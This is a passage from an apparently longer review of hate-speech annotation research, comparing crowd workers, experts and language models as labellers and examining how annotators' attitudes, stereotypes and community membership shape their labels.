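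The label also changes how the languages compare. ALTO counts damning, such as praying for someone's death, as a form of threat, even though the person praying may not intend to do anything. Zhang and colleagues note that threats are most common in Arabic, with 32 posts against 24 in French and 12 in Swahili. Without damning, French has the most, with 23 posts against about 12 in Arabic.

Dropping the label would hide a form of abuse that matters in Arabic, but keeping it in every language adds a category whose reliability nobody can measure in French or Swahili. Every language could use the same Tier 1 and have its own Tier 2, as long as comparisons between languages used only Tier 1 and the Tier 1 definition specified how to classify curses.

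HateDay left its categories open in another way, by having annotators name the target of each hateful tweet in their own words. Hatred based on caste appeared only in the Indian sample, so no other team needed a label for it. The drawback is that someone must judge which answers mean the same thing and group them before calculating agreement.

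## Where crowd workers, experts and language models disagree

Most comparisons so far have been between people who labelled different posts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026) compares how crowd workers, an expert and two language models answered the same two questions about German TikTok comments. The comments appeared under videos from six political parties. Annotators said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as "anti-immigrant" if both answers were yes.

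### Six people from Prolific

The researchers recruited eight proficient German speakers on Prolific as crowd workers and kept six, all living in Germany. Four were native speakers, and the other two had Portuguese and Japanese as their first languages. They earned £9 an hour, passed a test on 50 comments and answered attention checks throughout. This small, screened pool was much more like *AfriHate*'s than like the 579 workers of the Toloka trial.

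One of the two rejected workers had failed the attention checks. The other passed them, but their average kappa with the rest of the workers was only 0.13 on the question about negative portrayal. Removing a worker for disagreeing raises agreement among those who stay, whether or not that worker was careless.

Agreement among the six workers was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments that all six labelled and 0.43 on 950 that three labelled. In the main round, one worker called 37% of the comments anti-immigrant, while three others did so for 16–17%. The gap depended on the topic. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the strictest worker applied the label to 65% and the others to 18–33%. For comments supporting the far-right party AfD, all six workers' shares were within a few percentage points of each other.

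An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers, and agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the workers were unanimous and 71.8% of the 39 where they split. Eleven of the 14 disagreements were on split comments, the kind that Waseem proposed sending to experts.

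In Waseem's experiment, the crowd's majority agreed less with the activists than the workers did with one another. The TikTok workers agreed less with one another (kappa 0.47) than their majority did with the expert (0.73). This suggests that the workers applied the same threshold as the expert but made partly random errors around it. Using the same two questions probably helped. But the check relies on one person, described only as a "domain expert", and on 120 comments, which gives the 88.3% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points.

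### Where the models flagged too much

The expert agreed with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 75.8% of the same comments. An average individual worker agreed with Qwen more often, on 84.6%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements between the expert and Qwen, Qwen labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert did not. The expert's notes suggest that Qwen sometimes treated vague comments as being about immigrants, or criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards people.

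The conflicts over policy may come partly from the guidelines. The models and the workers received identical guidelines, which list deportation rhetoric and calls for stricter borders as negative portrayals of immigrants. The expert required clear derogation of migrants as a group. For comments about border control, the share labelled anti-immigrant was 55 percentage points higher for Qwen than for the workers, and 49 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers attribute the gaps to border vocabulary that appears alongside negative wording. The models may also have applied the written rule more literally than people did.

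GPT-5.2's labels also depended on how the researchers asked. It labelled 30.2% of 25,974 comments anti-immigrant when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked the two separate ones. The researchers attribute the drop to splitting the question. They had introduced the split after ten other Prolific workers reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175 with a single question. However, the model's single-question prompt also defined opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so the change of definition may explain part of the drop.

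*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a similar tendency in gpt-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on 7,838 texts generated by other language models. Gpt-5-mini matched the human labels on 86.4% of the texts. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and labelled 270 texts not hateful that people had labelled hateful. This tendency would matter most on random samples of tweets, where hate is rare.

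### Training classifiers on model labels

The TikTok researchers also trained four small classifiers on each source of labels and tested them on comments that several workers had labelled. The table gives the macro F1, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Source of training labels | 3,800 comments | 24,774 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.732 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.710 | 0.735 |

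GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of workers' labels, and a larger set of them was slightly more useful. The larger set cost $28, compared with $316 for the workers' 3,800 labels. However, one of the four classifiers did better with the workers' labels (0.740 against 0.718).

The comparison favours the models in one respect. Each training label from the workers came from one person, so it depended on whether a strict or a lenient worker happened to receive the comment. The test labels came from three or six people. A fairer comparison would use the majority label of three workers for training, which would cost about $950. Human labels also remained the standard throughout, since the researchers needed comments labelled by several workers to find out that GPT-5.2's labels worked better than Qwen's.

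The classifiers trained on the workers' labels made about 2.1 false alarms for every anti-immigrant comment they missed. The ratio was the same with GPT-5.2's larger set and 3.2 with Qwen's. Classifiers trained on the workers' labels assigned more than 90% confidence to 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for Qwen's. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human moderators would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on the language models' labels. Training on six people's conflicting thresholds may make classifiers less confident.

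### Languages with little data

These results may not carry over to languages that are rarer in the models' training data. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models sort 5,000 Bangla comments into six categories, including harassment, violence and "not hateful". They told each model to answer as annotators with different identities, such as male or female. The labels changed with the identity and with the wording of the prompt, and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o mini, answering as a politician, had a kappa of 0.42 with the human labels.

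This is weak evidence about current models, because the newest ones tested, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0, are several generations old. The identity test is also ambiguous, because a model that changes its answer when told to answer as a woman may be following the instruction, and real men and women sometimes differ too. Some categories overlap, and not everything in them is hate speech as most datasets define it. For example, one comment labelled "violence" calls for a named man to be beaten with shoes, which threatens an individual rather than a group.

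For Hausa, Onuoha and colleagues mention a test on a different task in which a model matched human judgements 69.4% of the time. They rightly do not count this as annotator agreement. A model and a person can match because both react to a familiar slur, which does not show whether two Hausa speakers would agree. So it is still unclear whether models could relieve the shortage of Amharic or Somali annotators. To find out, researchers would first need native speakers to label a test sample in each language.

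### Workers' attitudes

People who receive the same post and the same instructions may label it differently because of their own views. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 109 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study used 140 tweets involving seven public figures, 50 of which the researchers had labelled as misogynistic hate speech. Each worker judged 15 tweets with a yes or no, and for 15 others chose between five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech". The workers then filled in questionnaires on personality, morality and sexism.

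The workers hardly agreed with one another. Alpha was 0.15 for the yes-or-no question and 0.09 for the kinds of hate speech. The next table shows how strongly some questionnaire scores correlated with "accuracy", meaning agreement with the researchers' labels.

| Trait | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moral integrity (wanting one's actions to match one's principles) | −0.61 |
| Benevolent sexism (believing that women need protection) | −0.47 |
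| Hostile sexism | −0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.46 |

On the yes-or-no question, left-leaning workers matched the researchers on 70% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 63% and centrists on 58%. Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy, although women called 42% of tweets hateful and men 31%.

These findings depend on treating the researchers' labels as the truth. Two researchers labelled the tweets, and a third, a specialist in discrimination law, resolved their disagreements. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels are not ground truth. The study's design can't show whether left-leaning workers recognised misogyny better or shared the researchers' politics.

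The accuracy figures are also low. With yes-or-no labels, the average worker matched the researchers on 64% of the tweets, the same as someone who answered "not hate speech" every time. When workers could choose "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, average accuracy fell to 59%. They flagged more of the hateful tweets (75%, up from 50%) but also more of the others (50%, up from 28%). Because five of the six options meant "hate", a worker who clicked at random would have flagged 83% of the tweets.

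Careless answering could produce some of the correlations between workers' traits and their accuracy. A worker who clicks at random has low accuracy and probably scores near the middle of every questionnaire scale. Careful workers tend to describe themselves as conscientious and agreeable, so these traits would predict accuracy even if they had no effect on judgement. Careless answering would also explain why workers who placed themselves in the political centre were the least accurate with both sets of labels. The researchers removed nine people who failed an attention check, but used only two checks. They suggest, but did not test, that people with high moral integrity did worse because matching experts means suppressing one's own values.

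Interviews with nine other workers give some support to the idea that people suppress their views. Most put the instructions before their own opinions because a requester can refuse to pay. One said that requesters are "not looking for my opinion". An experienced worker felt secure enough to apply his own judgement, and another said that his answers could depend on his mood. Dataset makers who want crowd workers' personal opinions should guarantee payment whatever the answer, because workers may otherwise guess what the requester wants.

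Researchers can study how annotators' attitudes are related to their labels without treating any label as correct. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how racist and how offensive they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people in these ratings. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the association was in the same direction.

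Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, but rated the posts in African American English as more offensive. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment, right-leaning workers flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones. The effect of changing the annotator pool depends on what the posts are about, so no single correction for strict or lenient annotators would work.

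### Stereotypes in expert labels

Expert labels may also follow stereotypes. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared members of the public with the annotators of a large collection of posts from Gab. The members of the public were 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They rated the typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and intelligence, then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group.

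People who considered a group more intelligent labelled more of the posts about it hateful. The increase was 3% for each point on an eight-point scale, or about 23% from one end to the other. How warm they considered the group had no significant effect.

The 18 "expert" annotators of the Gab posts were psychology undergraduates working as research assistants, who had studied a manual and passed a test of about 30 messages. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated the stereotype of each group from how closely its name was associated with words for competence in Wikipedia articles, rather than measuring these annotators' beliefs. The assistants' majority label was more often "hate" for posts that mentioned groups with a low competence score, the opposite of the pattern among the public.

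Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, had trained with a focus on harm to marginalised groups. Gab users may also attack those groups more often, in which case the labels are right. The results show that expert labels vary with stereotypes found in the language, but not that the experts' own stereotypes caused this.

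A comparison on the same posts would be more informative, and the data already exist because the 56 posts came from the Gab collection. But the researchers chose those posts because the assistants had disagreed about them, so a single vote may have decided many of the assistants' majority labels.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels, and all three produced more false positives on posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores.

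### Disagreement within targeted communities

Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that people with lived experience of a kind of abuse are best able to recognise it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of a targeted community agree with one another about reclaimed slurs, which members use among themselves out of friendship or pride. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators each labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. In total, 21 people completed the task, though the paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators for each slur.

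Annotators answered the question about reporting a post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

| Krippendorff's alpha | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

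Agreement was low even when the author's identity was fixed, so missing information about the author cannot be the only cause of the disagreement. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that their experiences differed too much for a shared identity to produce agreement. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong to gay men. Another interviewee said that in some countries outside the United States, people use the b-word more openly to keep women subordinate.

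The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may understate how much annotators agreed. Nearly all of them may have wanted to report nearly every use by an outsider, and alpha falls when almost all labels are the same. Chance and colleagues do not report raw agreement for this question.

They also recruited through networks for AI researchers and gave no training, and some annotators spoke English as a second language. No outsiders labelled the same posts, so the experiment shows that members of a community can disagree, but not whether they recognise abuse better than outsiders do. Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish whether a post is hateful from whether a platform should remove it. The annotators did agree most on whether the use was derogatory, although agreement was still very low, at 0.33.

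The results also show that a single score or gold label cannot capture how annotators' judgments of a post change with its author. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a tool that rates how abusive a text is. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

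### Error to reduce or information to keep

Röttger and colleagues ask dataset makers to choose between surveying annotators' beliefs and encoding a single belief. That choice depends on how people will use the labels. One of the TikTok comments says that the AfD "is against criminal Ukrainians". All six workers agreed that the comment refers to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrays them negatively.

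A company training software to enforce its content policy needs a single answer to questions such as whether a remark about criminals within a group counts as an attack on the group. Somebody has to decide and write the answer into the guidelines. Other answers then count as errors, which may be due to a careless annotator, a gap in the guidelines or poor categories. People can also read a written rule and object to it, but the rule may reflect only the views of those who wrote it, and the software then applies it to everyone.

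For research on public opinion, or for predicting how users will react to a post, the four-to-two split is itself the result, but six people give only a rough estimate of how a population divides. Estimating the share of a population that finds one post hateful to within ten percentage points takes about 96 people. At the TikTok study's price of about $0.083 per label, 100 labels for each of its 5,000 comments would cost about $41,600, a hundred times what the researchers paid. Sap and colleagues could afford 641 people because they used only 15 posts. Three annotators per post are too few to measure opinion about any single post, though pooling their labels across posts may reveal differences between groups of annotators.

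A dataset that keeps annotators' disagreements also keeps their mistakes, since a worker who misread a sarcastic comment looks the same in the data as one who holds a minority view. Grouping annotators who often agree, as *Beyond Majority Voting* did with *AfriHate*, does not separate mistakes from minority views. Asking annotators to label some posts again a few weeks later would help, because people are more likely to repeat a label that reflects their view than one they chose by mistake.

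Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish prejudice from personal offence and recommend that annotators label the two separately. The prejudice labels would be suitable for testing whether software recognises abuse of a particular group. Because Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed so little, such a test would need several members of the group to label each post and a way to settle their disagreements.

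Nobody can recover annotators' personal opinions from labels collected under strict guidelines, so publishing every annotator's labels doesn't make one dataset suitable for every purpose. Dataset makers who need both guideline-based labels and personal opinions have to ask annotators separately whether a post breaks the rule and whether they personally find it hateful.
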